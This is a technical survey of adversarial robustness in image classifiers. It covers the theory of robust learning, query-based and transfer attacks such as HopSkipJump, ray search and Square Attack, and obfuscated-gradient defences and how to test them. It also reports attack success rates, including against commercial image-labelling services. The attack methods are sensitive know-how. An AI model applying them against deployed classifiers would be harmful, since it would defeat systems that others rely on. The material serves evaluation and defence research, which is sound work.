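The gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single step of size r. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection then holds it there. With a ten-step search, each update requires about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

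*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the outer update with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable and z is the worst permitted input, a small step that reduces the loss at z also reduces the inner maximum. In practice the search may miss the worst input. The network then trains against a weaker adversary than the defender intended, and a low training loss doesn't prove that the robust training error is low.

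For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the adversary can lower the score of the true class by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights. A feature therefore helps only if its class means are further than r from zero. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, training against a budget of 0.2 pushes the weak features' weights to 0.

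Adversarial training often works much better on the training data than on new data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set under attack. Its accuracy on test images was 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. Longer training can make the problem worse. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite experiments in which the robust training loss kept falling while performance under attack on new data got worse, which is called robust overfitting.

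### Why RERM can fail with any amount of data

A proper learner must return a classifier from the class H, while an improper learner may return any function. In ordinary learning, this restriction makes little difference because ERM is proper and nearly optimal, but it can make robust learning impossible. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even though the class always contains a classifier with no robust error.

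A version with 300 inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap shows the idea. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier, which answers 1 everywhere except at one weak point in each chosen input's perturbation set. No two classifiers share a weak point, and none of the 300 inputs is itself a weak point.

The VC dimension is 1 because the class can't shatter any two points. If both are weak points of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are weak points of different classifiers, no classifier labels both 0. But many more patterns of robust errors are possible, since a classifier can be vulnerable at any 100 of the 300 inputs.

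Now let one classifier be the target, and let the data be spread evenly over the 200 inputs where it has no weak point, all with label 1. A proper learner with 100 examples must return a classifier that is vulnerable at 100 inputs. It can choose one that isn't vulnerable at the inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which of the other inputs are among the 200. At least half of them are, so on average at least 50 of the returned classifier's vulnerable inputs are among the 200. Its average robust error is therefore at least 50/200, or 25%.

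More examples would solve this particular problem, so Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such constructions, each on a separate group of inputs, into a single class. For any proper learner and any sample size, there is then a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The 300-input problem is trivial for an improper learner, which can output the classifier that always answers 1. That classifier is outside the class but makes no robust errors. A majority vote of any three different members of the class also makes no robust errors, because no two members are wrong at the same point.

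### The cost of the first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that improper learners succeed for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation map. Their algorithm runs RERM on small subsets of the training data. It then selects from the resulting classifiers by boosting, which gives more weight to inputs that the current classifiers get wrong. The majority vote of the selected classifiers is right on every permitted change to every training example. Because a small number of training examples determines the vote, it is also accurate on new data.

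If H contains a classifier with no robust error, this algorithm needs d·d\*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d\* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in H for which every combination of answers occurs on some input. For linear classifiers d\* is of the same order as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1. When d is 10, that is 2,047, so the bound is about 2,000 times the number of examples ordinary learning requires. The algorithm also calls RERM on the order of n^d times for n examples, which is 10^30 when n is 1,000 and d is 10.

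### Voting over random subsamples

Two papers removed the factor d\* from the sample size in 2026. In August, Montasser proved that bagging is enough. Bagging is a technique from the 1990s that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser's learner repeats three steps about d\* + log(1/δ) times, up to a constant:

1. Choose a random length t between a quarter of the sample and the whole sample, and keep the first t examples.
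2. Draw t examples from these at random, with repetition.
3. Run RERM on the draw.

In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same result independently with what they call binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2. They also found the optimal rate when no classifier in H is free of robust error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of their learned classifier is at most

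R\* + C · [√(R\* · (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m],

where R\* is the lowest robust error in H and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. If C were 1, a learner with d = 10, δ = 5%, R\* = 20% and 10,000 examples would come within about 1.7 percentage points of R\*. With R\* = 0, its robust error would be at most 0.13%.

| Examples needed, ignoring constants and δ | Montasser and colleagues | Montasser | Hanneke and Shaeiri |
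|---|---|---|---|
| R\* = 0 | d·d\*/ε, with logarithms | d/ε | d/ε |
| Any R\* | d·d\*/ε², with logarithms | d/ε², with logarithms | d/ε² |

No learner can reduce the number of examples in the last column by more than a constant factor for all perturbation maps. When U(x) contains only x, robust learning is ordinary learning, which already needs this many examples.

The vote works because minimisers trained on different samples tend to have different weak points. A single minimiser may be vulnerable near a large share of inputs, as in the example with 300 inputs, but Montasser proves that for most examples, even the worst permitted perturbation fools only a small share of the minimisers. The adversary has to submit the same z to all of them, so on those examples it cannot fool a majority.

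### The counting proof

In their proof for the case R\* = 0, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove each of the m training examples in turn, train the vote on the rest, and check whether some permitted change to the removed example makes the vote misclassify it. They show that this happens for at most 60d examples, however large m is.

For each of the q examples, the proof fixes one perturbation z_i, called a witness, that fools the vote over all subsets of the remaining examples. The proof relies on the fact that the minimiser trained on any subset containing example i labels z_i correctly, because it fits every permitted change to its training examples.

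1. Many subsets produce many errors. The vote without example i is wrong at z_i, so at least half the subsets that omit i give a minimiser that is wrong there. These are at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. The average minimiser is therefore wrong on at least q/4 witnesses. Since none can be wrong on more than q, at least 1/16 of all subsets must give minimisers that are wrong on q/5 or more.
2. No large pattern of errors can occur often. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. So at least 2^m / (16 · (eq/d)^d) subsets share a single pattern with q/5 or more errors. All of these subsets must omit every example whose witness the pattern gets wrong, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do.

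Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for larger q, because the left side grows faster. The same calculation works for every d.

A new input plays the same role as a removed training example, so the expected robust error after m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. For d = 1, this bound guarantees an expected error of at most 1% with 6,000 examples. For a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri train votes on many initial segments of the data and take a majority of those votes. When R\* is positive, the learner averages the votes' scores and uses held-out examples to choose the share of votes required for label 1, instead of fixing it at one half.

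The proof uses an exact vote over 2^m subsets, but a random selection of subsets is enough, and its size depends on d\* rather than on 2^m. The RERM calls can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the result of the previous one.

A majority vote of classifiers can sometimes be converted back into a single member of their class. For instance, the majority vote of cuts on a line is a cut at their median position. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that proper robust learning works whenever a class has a finite projection number. This number, which is 2 for cuts, is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any list of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent.

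### How many calls to the minimiser are necessary

The factor d\* now appears in the number of RERM calls instead of the number of examples, and there it can't be avoided. Montasser proves that for every d, there are classes of VC dimension d with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes at most d\* − 1 calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a vote over three ERM classifiers is enough for every d.

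When d is 1, d\* is 3, so two calls are too few. Suppose the class is very large and the two calls return classifiers f₁ and f₂, both of which have robust error. The construction contains an input u that f₁ labels 0 and all other classifiers label 1, and an input v that f₂ labels 1 and all other classifiers label 0. Both f₁ and f₂ therefore give u and v the same label, while the correct classifier labels u 1 and v 0. The adversary can move an input of class 1 to u or an input of class 0 to v. The learner knows the pair but can't tell which is u and which is v, so any answer is wrong about half the time.

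This bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. It is also a worst case, since d\* is small for linear classifiers.

For neural networks, a larger obstacle is that the theorems assume an exact minimiser, while adversarial training is a heuristic that may not find one. The VC dimension of a modern network also usually exceeds its number of training images, so the bounds are useless as numerical guarantees. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote over adversarially trained networks reduces robust overfitting.

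### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, the two classes are normal distributions in p dimensions with opposite means. Ordinary learning succeeds with one example, but for a constant ℓ∞ budget r, any algorithm needs on the order of r²√p examples to learn robustly, up to a logarithmic factor.

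Suppose a dataset has 10,000 features, each with mean 1 in class 1, mean −1 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes a single example, multiplies it by its label (±1), and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the weak evidence from all the features adds up to a score of about 10,000 in favour of the true class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the ordinary error is about 0.004%.

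The weights are mostly noise, and the adversary can exploit all of it. Their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,300, which causes an error on almost every input. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights. The adversary can then lower the score by only about 7,500, and the robust error falls to about 0.4%.

These results are consistent with the theorems of 2026, which concern the number of examples that is enough for every distribution. Linear classifiers through the origin with 10,000 features have VC dimension 10,000, so the general bound is of order 10,000/ε for both ordinary and robust learning. The normal distributions are an easy case, where ordinary learning needs far fewer examples. Robust learning needs more than one example in this case, but still far fewer than the general bound. Robustness can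 therefore raise the requirement for a particular distribution without raising the worst-case requirement.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the classifier. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues let every feature be either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But if the classifier first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, it undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, and one example is enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step made networks much more robust on them.

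### A cost that more data cannot remove

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, don't restrict the classifier to a class of finite VC dimension. They assume instead that the probability of label 1 changes smoothly from one input to the next. Their result measures how far the robust error exceeds the lowest error possible without an adversary. If the probability is equally smooth in all p directions and αβ < 1, the best achievable excess in the worst case is, up to constants,

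n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+p)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)),

where n is the number of examples and r the Euclidean budget. A larger β means a smoother probability, and a larger α means fewer inputs whose label is close to a coin toss.

The first term is the usual error from learning with n examples, and the second depends only on the budget r. With p = 2, β = 1 and α = 0.5, the terms are n^(−0.375) and r^0.75. For a budget of 0.01, they are equal at 10,000 examples, where each is about 0.03. A million examples would reduce the first to about 0.006 and leave the second unchanged.

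The second term arises where the more likely label switches back and forth over short distances. In a region of width h, a classifier can switch its prediction too, which exposes inputs within r of the boundary, or it can keep the same prediction and add about h^(β+1) to its ordinary error. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the two options add equal error at a width of about 0.1, so a robust classifier should not switch in narrower regions. This can make it less accurate on unaltered inputs, and Zhang and colleagues show that for some budgets a classifier with the best ordinary rate can't also have the best robust rate.

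These rates are consistent with the theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which compare the learner with R\*. R\* already includes any loss that the budget makes unavoidable, while Zhang and colleagues report that loss separately. In both cases, robustness increases the worst-case loss from limited data by at most a constant factor.

### When robust learning takes too long

A learner may have enough data and still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four explanations for why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. They argue against the data explanation because RERM can choose among N candidate classifiers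 with a number of examples proportional to log N. They then construct a task that a linear classifier solves easily when there is no adversary. To solve it robustly, any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, as most learning algorithms do, needs exponentially many of them.

Later constructions rely on cryptography and cover all efficient algorithms. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, use a pseudorandom function F_k, which outputs one bit for each string x. Without the secret key k, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. An input of class b has two parts:

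- an error-correcting encoding of x together with F_k(x) for class 0, or with the opposite bit for class 1
- the label b itself, as a single bit with no protection.

Ordinary learning is trivial because the classifier can read the label bit. The adversary only needs to set this bit to 0 in every input. The classifier must then work out the class from the encoding, which amounts to predicting F_k. No efficient learner can do this noticeably better than guessing.

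A fast, robust classifier nevertheless exists. It stores k, decodes the input, computes F_k(x) and compares the result with the encoded bit. The code lets it withstand changes to an eighth of the bits. A learner with unlimited time could also find k from few examples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 300 examples would almost certainly identify a 256-bit key, but the learner would have to try up to 2^256 keys.

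The idea of adding the label as an unprotected feature comes from the two earlier papers by Bubeck and coauthors. The second, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), uses a task in which the classifier must distinguish pseudorandom strings from truly random ones, which is easy only for someone who knows the factors of a large number. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the efficient classifier in that construction can correct only a constant number of flipped bits. The error-correcting code removes this limitation.

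If F_k is replaced by a function that no efficient algorithm can compute more accurately than by guessing, even with stored advice, then no efficient classifier is robust, though a slow one can be, by decoding the input and computing the function by brute force.

Such tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to think that natural ones are different. They prove that any task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would find it very surprising if photographs of animals produced one, so they suggest that efficient robust learners for natural tasks may exist but have not been found yet. But their proof requires a single efficient adversary that defeats every efficient learner, so a natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding a one-way function.

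### Learning by querying an attacker

Oracle access can also help the defender when nobody can specify the perturbation set explicitly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* presents learning algorithms that train with the perfect attack oracle introduced earlier.

The simplest algorithm in the paper uses an online learner, which updates its classifier after every mistake. The algorithm goes through the training set and gives the oracle each example along with the current classifier. When the oracle returns a harmful z, the algorithm passes z to the online learner as a new example, with the label of the original. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

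The algorithm makes at most L updates, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the best online learner makes on the worst sequence of examples. For 1,024 cuts on a line, L is 10, because each mistake can rule out half of the remaining cuts. With 1,000 training examples, the algorithm then makes at most 10 updates and 11 passes, or 11,000 oracle calls. About L/ε examples, plus a term for the failure probability, are enough for a robust error of ε.

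For cuts, every learner needs on the order of L calls, even if it knows the data distribution exactly. For a general class, the paper also gives a learner whose sample size depends only on d and d\*, but its number of calls is exponential in both. With Montasser's bagging result, the number of calls is L times a polynomial in d and d\*.

Real attack programs, such as a projected-gradient search, miss some harmful changes. If the program doesn't adapt over time, a learner can still achieve low error against it with on the order of L examples and calls, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee doesn't cover a stronger attack that appears later. If the defender can keep updating the classifier, at most L attacks succeed, whatever the attacker does within the perturbation set, provided that H contains a classifier with no robust error and every successful attack reveals the true label.

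### Competing against a slightly larger budget

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) relaxes the learner's task in another way. The adversary has a budget r, but the learner has to match only the best classifier in H for a larger budget (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. The guarantee becomes

robust error at budget r ≤ lowest robust error in H at budget (1 + γ)r + ε.

In the unit interval example with budget 0.2 and γ = 0.25, a tolerant learner is compared with the best threshold for a budget of 0.25. That threshold has a robust error of 30%, whereas the best for 0.2 has 20%. The learner's error may therefore be 10 percentage points higher than necessary. The relaxation adds little error only if the lowest robust error barely rises between the two budgets.

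Before 2026, allowing tolerance clearly reduced the number of examples needed, because it replaced the product d·d\* with a nearly linear dependence on d. In p dimensions, the best earlier bound still contained a term of order d · p · log(1 + 1/γ), which grows as the tolerance shrinks. By Montasser's theorem, about d/ε examples suffice without tolerance, so allowing it no longer has this advantage.

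Tolerance can still allow simpler learners. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, a tolerant version of RERM works under additional geometric conditions. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives "almost proper" learners that need no such conditions on H. But even with tolerance, some classes of VC dimension 1 have no fully proper robust learner.

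## Testing a trained classifier with queries

Nobody can check every permitted change to every input of a neural network, so testers run attacks and count the errors they cause. This count gives a lower bound on the robust error, and a weak attack makes a classifier look robust. For example, the interval classifier with a flaw hidden in one of 500 positions has a robust error of 30%. A test that tries 100 of the positions misses the flaw with probability 80%, in which case the measured robust error is 0. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

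Query attacks are useful to a defender even if no outsider will ever attack the classifier. They need no gradients, so they can expose errors that a gradient attack misses.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An adversary with score feedback can estimate the gradient from differences between answers. Suppose inputs have two features, and the log-odds that the classifier gives to the true class are

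f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂².

The classifier is right when f is positive. The adversary doesn't know the formula for f, but at any point it queries, it can work out the value of f from the confidence score. It starts at (0.5, 0.5), where f is 1, and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

The method of finite differences changes one feature at a time, here by 0.1 in each direction:

- For the first feature, f(0.6, 0.5) = 1.3 and f(0.4, 0.5) = 0.7, so the slope is (1.3 − 0.7)/0.2 = 3.
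- For the second feature, f(0.5, 0.6) = 0.78 and f(0.5, 0.4) = 1.18, so the slope is (0.78 − 1.18)/0.2 = −2.

The adversary should therefore lower the first feature and raise the second. Using the full budget moves the input to (0.3, 0.7), where f is −0.08 and the classifier is wrong.

With d features, each gradient takes 2d queries. That is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 536,000 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Natural evolution strategies reduce the number by changing all features at once in random directions. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, use pairs of opposite points. For m directions δ_k drawn from a standard normal distribution and a step size σ, the estimate is

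g = (1/(2σm)) · sum over k of [f(x + σδ_k) − f(x − σδ_k)] · δ_k.

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and multiplying that slope by δ_k distributes it over the features. The errors cancel out as the number of directions grows.

Let σ be 0.1 and the first direction (1, 0.5). The two scores are 1.195 and 0.795, so the slope is 2 and the contribution is (2, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second feature. For a second direction (0.5, −1.5), the scores are 1.405 and 0.505, so the slope is 4.5 and the contribution is (2.25, −6.75). The average of the two contributions, (2.125, −2.875), differs considerably from the true gradient (3, −2), but both signs are correct, and an attack that moves every feature by the full budget uses only the signs.

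Using four queries per estimate saves nothing in two dimensions, where 2d is also four. With thousands of features, the adversary can use far fewer than 2d queries per estimate and take many small steps, so that the noise partly cancels across steps.

### Random search

Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, moves each colour channel inside it up or down by the full ℓ∞ budget, and keeps the change if the score of the true class falls relative to the others. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. In the two-feature example, a random search might start at the corner (0.7, 0.7), where f is 1.12. Reversing the change to the first feature gives (0.3, 0.7), where the classifier is wrong.

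Square Attack is the only query attack in AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The other three use gradients, according to Scionis and colleagues. Two are projected-gradient searches with different loss functions, and the third looks for a nearby point across the decision boundary.

### Following the boundary from labels

Label feedback is harder to use, because the label changes only at the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an input that the classifier labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else, and move it towards the original. Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes a random step along the boundary and then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new point if its label still differs from the original's.

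Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, attribute the high cost of this method to its reliance on random samples and its neglect of past answers. HopSkipJump makes better use of them:

1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search between the mislabelled input and the original.
2. Query random points close to it. Add up their directions, with a plus sign if the classifier mislabels the point and a minus sign if it doesn't. The sum points roughly straight into the mislabelled region.
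3. Move in that direction and return to step 1.

Ray search looks for the direction θ in which the distance g(θ) from the original input to a mislabelled point is smallest. Measuring g(θ) takes a binary search, but comparing a new direction with the current one takes only one query. The adversary moves the current distance along the new direction and checks the label there.

In the two-feature example, the ray that only lowers the first feature crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.333. Moving the same distance along (−1, 0.2) leads to about (0.173, 0.565), which the classifier mislabels, so the boundary is closer in that direction. Moving that distance along (−1, −0.2) leads to about (0.173, 0.435), where the label is still correct, so that direction is worse for the adversary.

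Sign-OPT, a ray search method, combines about 200 of these comparisons into one gradient estimate. Xu and colleagues calculate how good such an estimate is. With q random directions at right angles to each other and d features, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

(1/d) · (1 + 2(q − 1)/π).

For d = 3,072 and q = 200, the expected squared cosine is 0.042, which gives a cosine of about 0.2, where a perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1. If each comparison revealed the exact slope instead of just its sign, the expected squared cosine would be q/d, or 0.065, and the cosine about 0.26. Once the adversary has found the boundary, having only labels therefore makes its estimate only a little less accurate.

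RayS, another ray search method, considers only directions that move every feature up or down by the same amount, since the most damaging ℓ∞ changes often have this form. It starts by moving all features up. It then tries reversing the direction for each half of the features, each quarter, and so on, and keeps every reversal that shortens the distance to the boundary.

### Transfer from a substitute

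An adversary can also develop most of its attack on its own classifier. It submits inputs to the target, trains a substitute on the answers, and uses the substitute's gradients to compute input changes that make the substitute misclassify. It can then query the target near the substitute's decision boundary and retrain the substitute on the new answers. A change transfers if it also makes the target misclassify.

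The substitute doesn't have to match the target exactly. In the two-feature example, the target's boundary is the curve x₁ = 0.67x₂². A substitute fitted to the target's labels might have the straight boundary x₁ = 0.67x₂ − 0.11. Both classifiers become less confident when the first feature falls and the second rises, so an attack on the substitute also leads to (0.3, 0.7), which the target misclassifies.

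Transfer alone is usually weaker than a direct attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) compares three attacks on one defended network, Sense. A projected-gradient attack with full knowledge of the network succeeded on 40.1% of images, a query attack that estimates gradients from scores on 37.9%, and a transfer attack on 9.9%.

Substitutes are much more useful when combined with queries. Xu and colleagues used the gradients of two ready-made ImageNet networks, which were not trained on the target's answers, as extra directions for a ray search. After 2,000 queries to the target, the average ℓ2 size of the changes was 9.9, compared with 46.6 without substitutes. After 10,000 queries, the gap was smaller, at 3.1 compared with 9.3.

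### What attacks have cost since 2018

Early query attacks required many queries. Du and colleagues cite a label-only attack that took as many as 400,000 queries for one CIFAR-10 image, and an attack based on natural evolution strategies that took a median of more than 10,000 on an ImageNet network.

They reduced the average to 1,701 queries by removing the distortion limit. Their adversary starts with a uniformly grey image and adds visible noise until the classifier gives a chosen label. This worked every time. The grey image is useful only to someone who has no genuine picture of the chosen class to submit instead, such as a photo of a face that unlocks a system.

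Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the starting direction by deriving it from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. On an ImageNet network, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 along random normal noise. Their search then reverses whole runs of neighbouring values that move the same way, which reduces about 150,000 separate values to between 6,000 and 20,000 groups.

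Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, study the harder task of making the classifier output a chosen wrong label. They take a real image of the chosen class, alter it by rotation, cropping, noise or colour changes, and derive a direction from the result. One query tests whether that direction leads to the chosen class. If it does, the attack continues as in RayS.

The table shows results from all three recent papers. CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions.

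| Attack | Target | Wrong label | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ImageNet network | Any | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 66% with 100 queries, 97.5% with 1,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | CLIP on ImageNet | Any | ℓ2, about 12 | 16.2% with 2,000 queries, 30.7% with 10,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, two substitutes | CLIP on ImageNet | Any | ℓ2, about 12 | 48.7% with 2,000 queries, 78.8% with 10,000 |
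| Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network | Chosen | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 31.3% with 1,000 queries, 81.0% with 5,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Chosen | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 2.6% with 1,000 queries, 5.7% with 5,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues | ImageNet network | Chosen | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 24.6% with 1,000 queries, 40.2% with 5,000 |

On the network in the first row, HopSkipJump succeeded on 15% of images with 100 queries and RayS on 25%. Liu and colleagues used 200 images, so their 66% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They also attacked four commercial image-labelling services at the same budget and succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, averaging about 20 queries per success.

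Several of these budgets are much larger than the usual ones. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 is 51/255, whereas the usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. The ℓ2 budget for CLIP is about four times the usual budget of 3. The success rates therefore aren't directly comparable with benchmark results.

The 5.7% in the table is also a poor estimate of the robust error of adversarially trained networks. The attack saw only the labels the network predicted, and it had to produce one particular wrong label. When Athalye and colleagues attacked another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with full knowledge of the network and accepted any wrong label, its accuracy fell to 47% at nearly the same perturbation budget.

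### Signs of false robustness

Some defences stop gradient attacks without removing the classifier's errors. Suppose the two-feature classifier first rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. Tiny changes to the input (0.5, 0.5) now have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack cannot move from that input. But finite differences with a step of 0.1 still give slopes of 3 and −2, and the classifier is still wrong at (0.3, 0.7).

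Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three causes, each with a remedy:

- Operations such as rounding make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. The attacker runs the classifier as usual but computes the gradient as if the operation were a smooth one. For rounding, it can pretend that the output equals the input.
- Randomness in the classifier makes each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
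- Very long computations make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables for which they don't.

They examined nine defences that a machine learning conference had accepted in 2018 and that claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Against the new attacks, four of the seven had no accuracy left at the budgets their designers had chosen, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. (For three of them, the figure excludes the adversarial training that the designers proposed to add.)

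The paper lists five signs that a gradient attack is failing and that the measured robustness may be false:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many steps.
- Query or transfer attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- The error doesn't reach 100% when the attack has no budget limit.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the error.

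A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker with only query access can do, and a search with many steps includes the search with one. If the weaker attack causes more errors than the stronger one, the stronger one must have got stuck. The search may also be stuck if more steps don't raise the classifier's error while it is still low.

The third sign is an error below 100% when the adversary is unlimited, because every non-constant classifier has a robust error of 100% against such an adversary. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 already allows any image to be replaced with any other. If a gradient attack achieves an error of only 80% at this budget, it has missed changes that are trivial to find, and its results at smaller budgets are suspect too.

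A similar check works at half that budget, which is enough for the adversary to turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, the robust error is then at least 90%.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five checks for one network. At a budget of 8/255, the strongest attack, a white-box attack with 20 steps, reduced accuracy the most, to 43.7%, compared with 59.2% under a transfer attack and 76.3% under a one-step attack. At 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell to 10.7%, 0.5% and 0%. The random-sampling check was much weaker because it used only 100 points per image, while Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

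Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might be incomplete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defence makes the network random and passes all five checks, but an attack that averages gradients over the randomness still broke it.

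The Sense network from the transfer comparison is another case. Many attacks maximise the difference between the scores of a wrong class and the true class. If one score has a much larger gradient, it dominates the search and leads it in a poor direction. The gradient is neither zero nor random, and Sense passed all five checks. The white-box attack beat the query attack, random sampling found no adversarial examples, and the error with no limit on the perturbation was 100%. A query attack that estimates the gradient of the same difference probably has the same weakness, which would explain why comparing the two attacks did not reveal the problem. Testers should therefore use attacks with different loss functions and search methods, and adapt at least one of them to the defence.

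### From one number to a curve

A curve of robust error over all budgets shows whether the error rises as it should, which a test at one budget can't show. For the threshold at 0.5 on the unit interval, the curve rises steadily from 0% at a budget of 0.1 to 100% at a budget of 0.5.

For a neural network, the tester can use attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image instead of any harmful change within a fixed budget. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255, where 0 means the classifier is wrong on the unchanged image. The measured robust error is 40% at 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 100% at 14/255. If a second attack finds a change of 7 for the fourth image, the error at 8/255 rises to 80%. Taking the smallest change that any attack finds for each image gives the best available estimate, which Scionis and colleagues call the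 attack frontier.

Running every attack in full is slow, so smaller combinations were published in July 2026. The selection started with seven attack methods and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever one improved the estimate most per unit of computation. The combinations use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. These passes include gradient computations, so they aren't oracle queries.

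The largest set came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack in 35 of 39 comparisons on networks not used to design it. At the usual budgets the difference was often small, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack sometimes missed many errors. For example, at a budget of 3, one ImageNet network had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the largest set.

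The curves can also change which network looks best. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network was about one percentage point behind the two leaders. But it ranked first by area under the accuracy curve because it was more accurate at other budgets.

A partial test can be enough to reject a defence, because further computation can only find smaller harmful changes, which may raise the measured error but cannot lower it. If a new defence has a higher error after 4,000 passes than an established one has after 12,000 at every perturbation budget, the tester can stop.

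The main weakness of the new sets is that all their attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets can't reliably test defences that obfuscate gradients. A tester should add a query attack such as Square Attack and include its results in the same curve.

### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The table gives the highest accuracy in each category, with each network measured under either AutoAttack or their largest set, whichever lowered its accuracy more.

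| Norm | CIFAR-10 budget | Highest accuracy | ImageNet budget | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | 51.7% | 40 | 40.7% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 3 | 31.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 67.8% | 4/255 | 53.9% |

On CIFAR-10, a different network performs best under each norm. These figures aren't the highest published in every category, since the 75.28% from *VanillaBench* is well above the CIFAR-10 figure for ℓ∞.

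### AI agents that break defences

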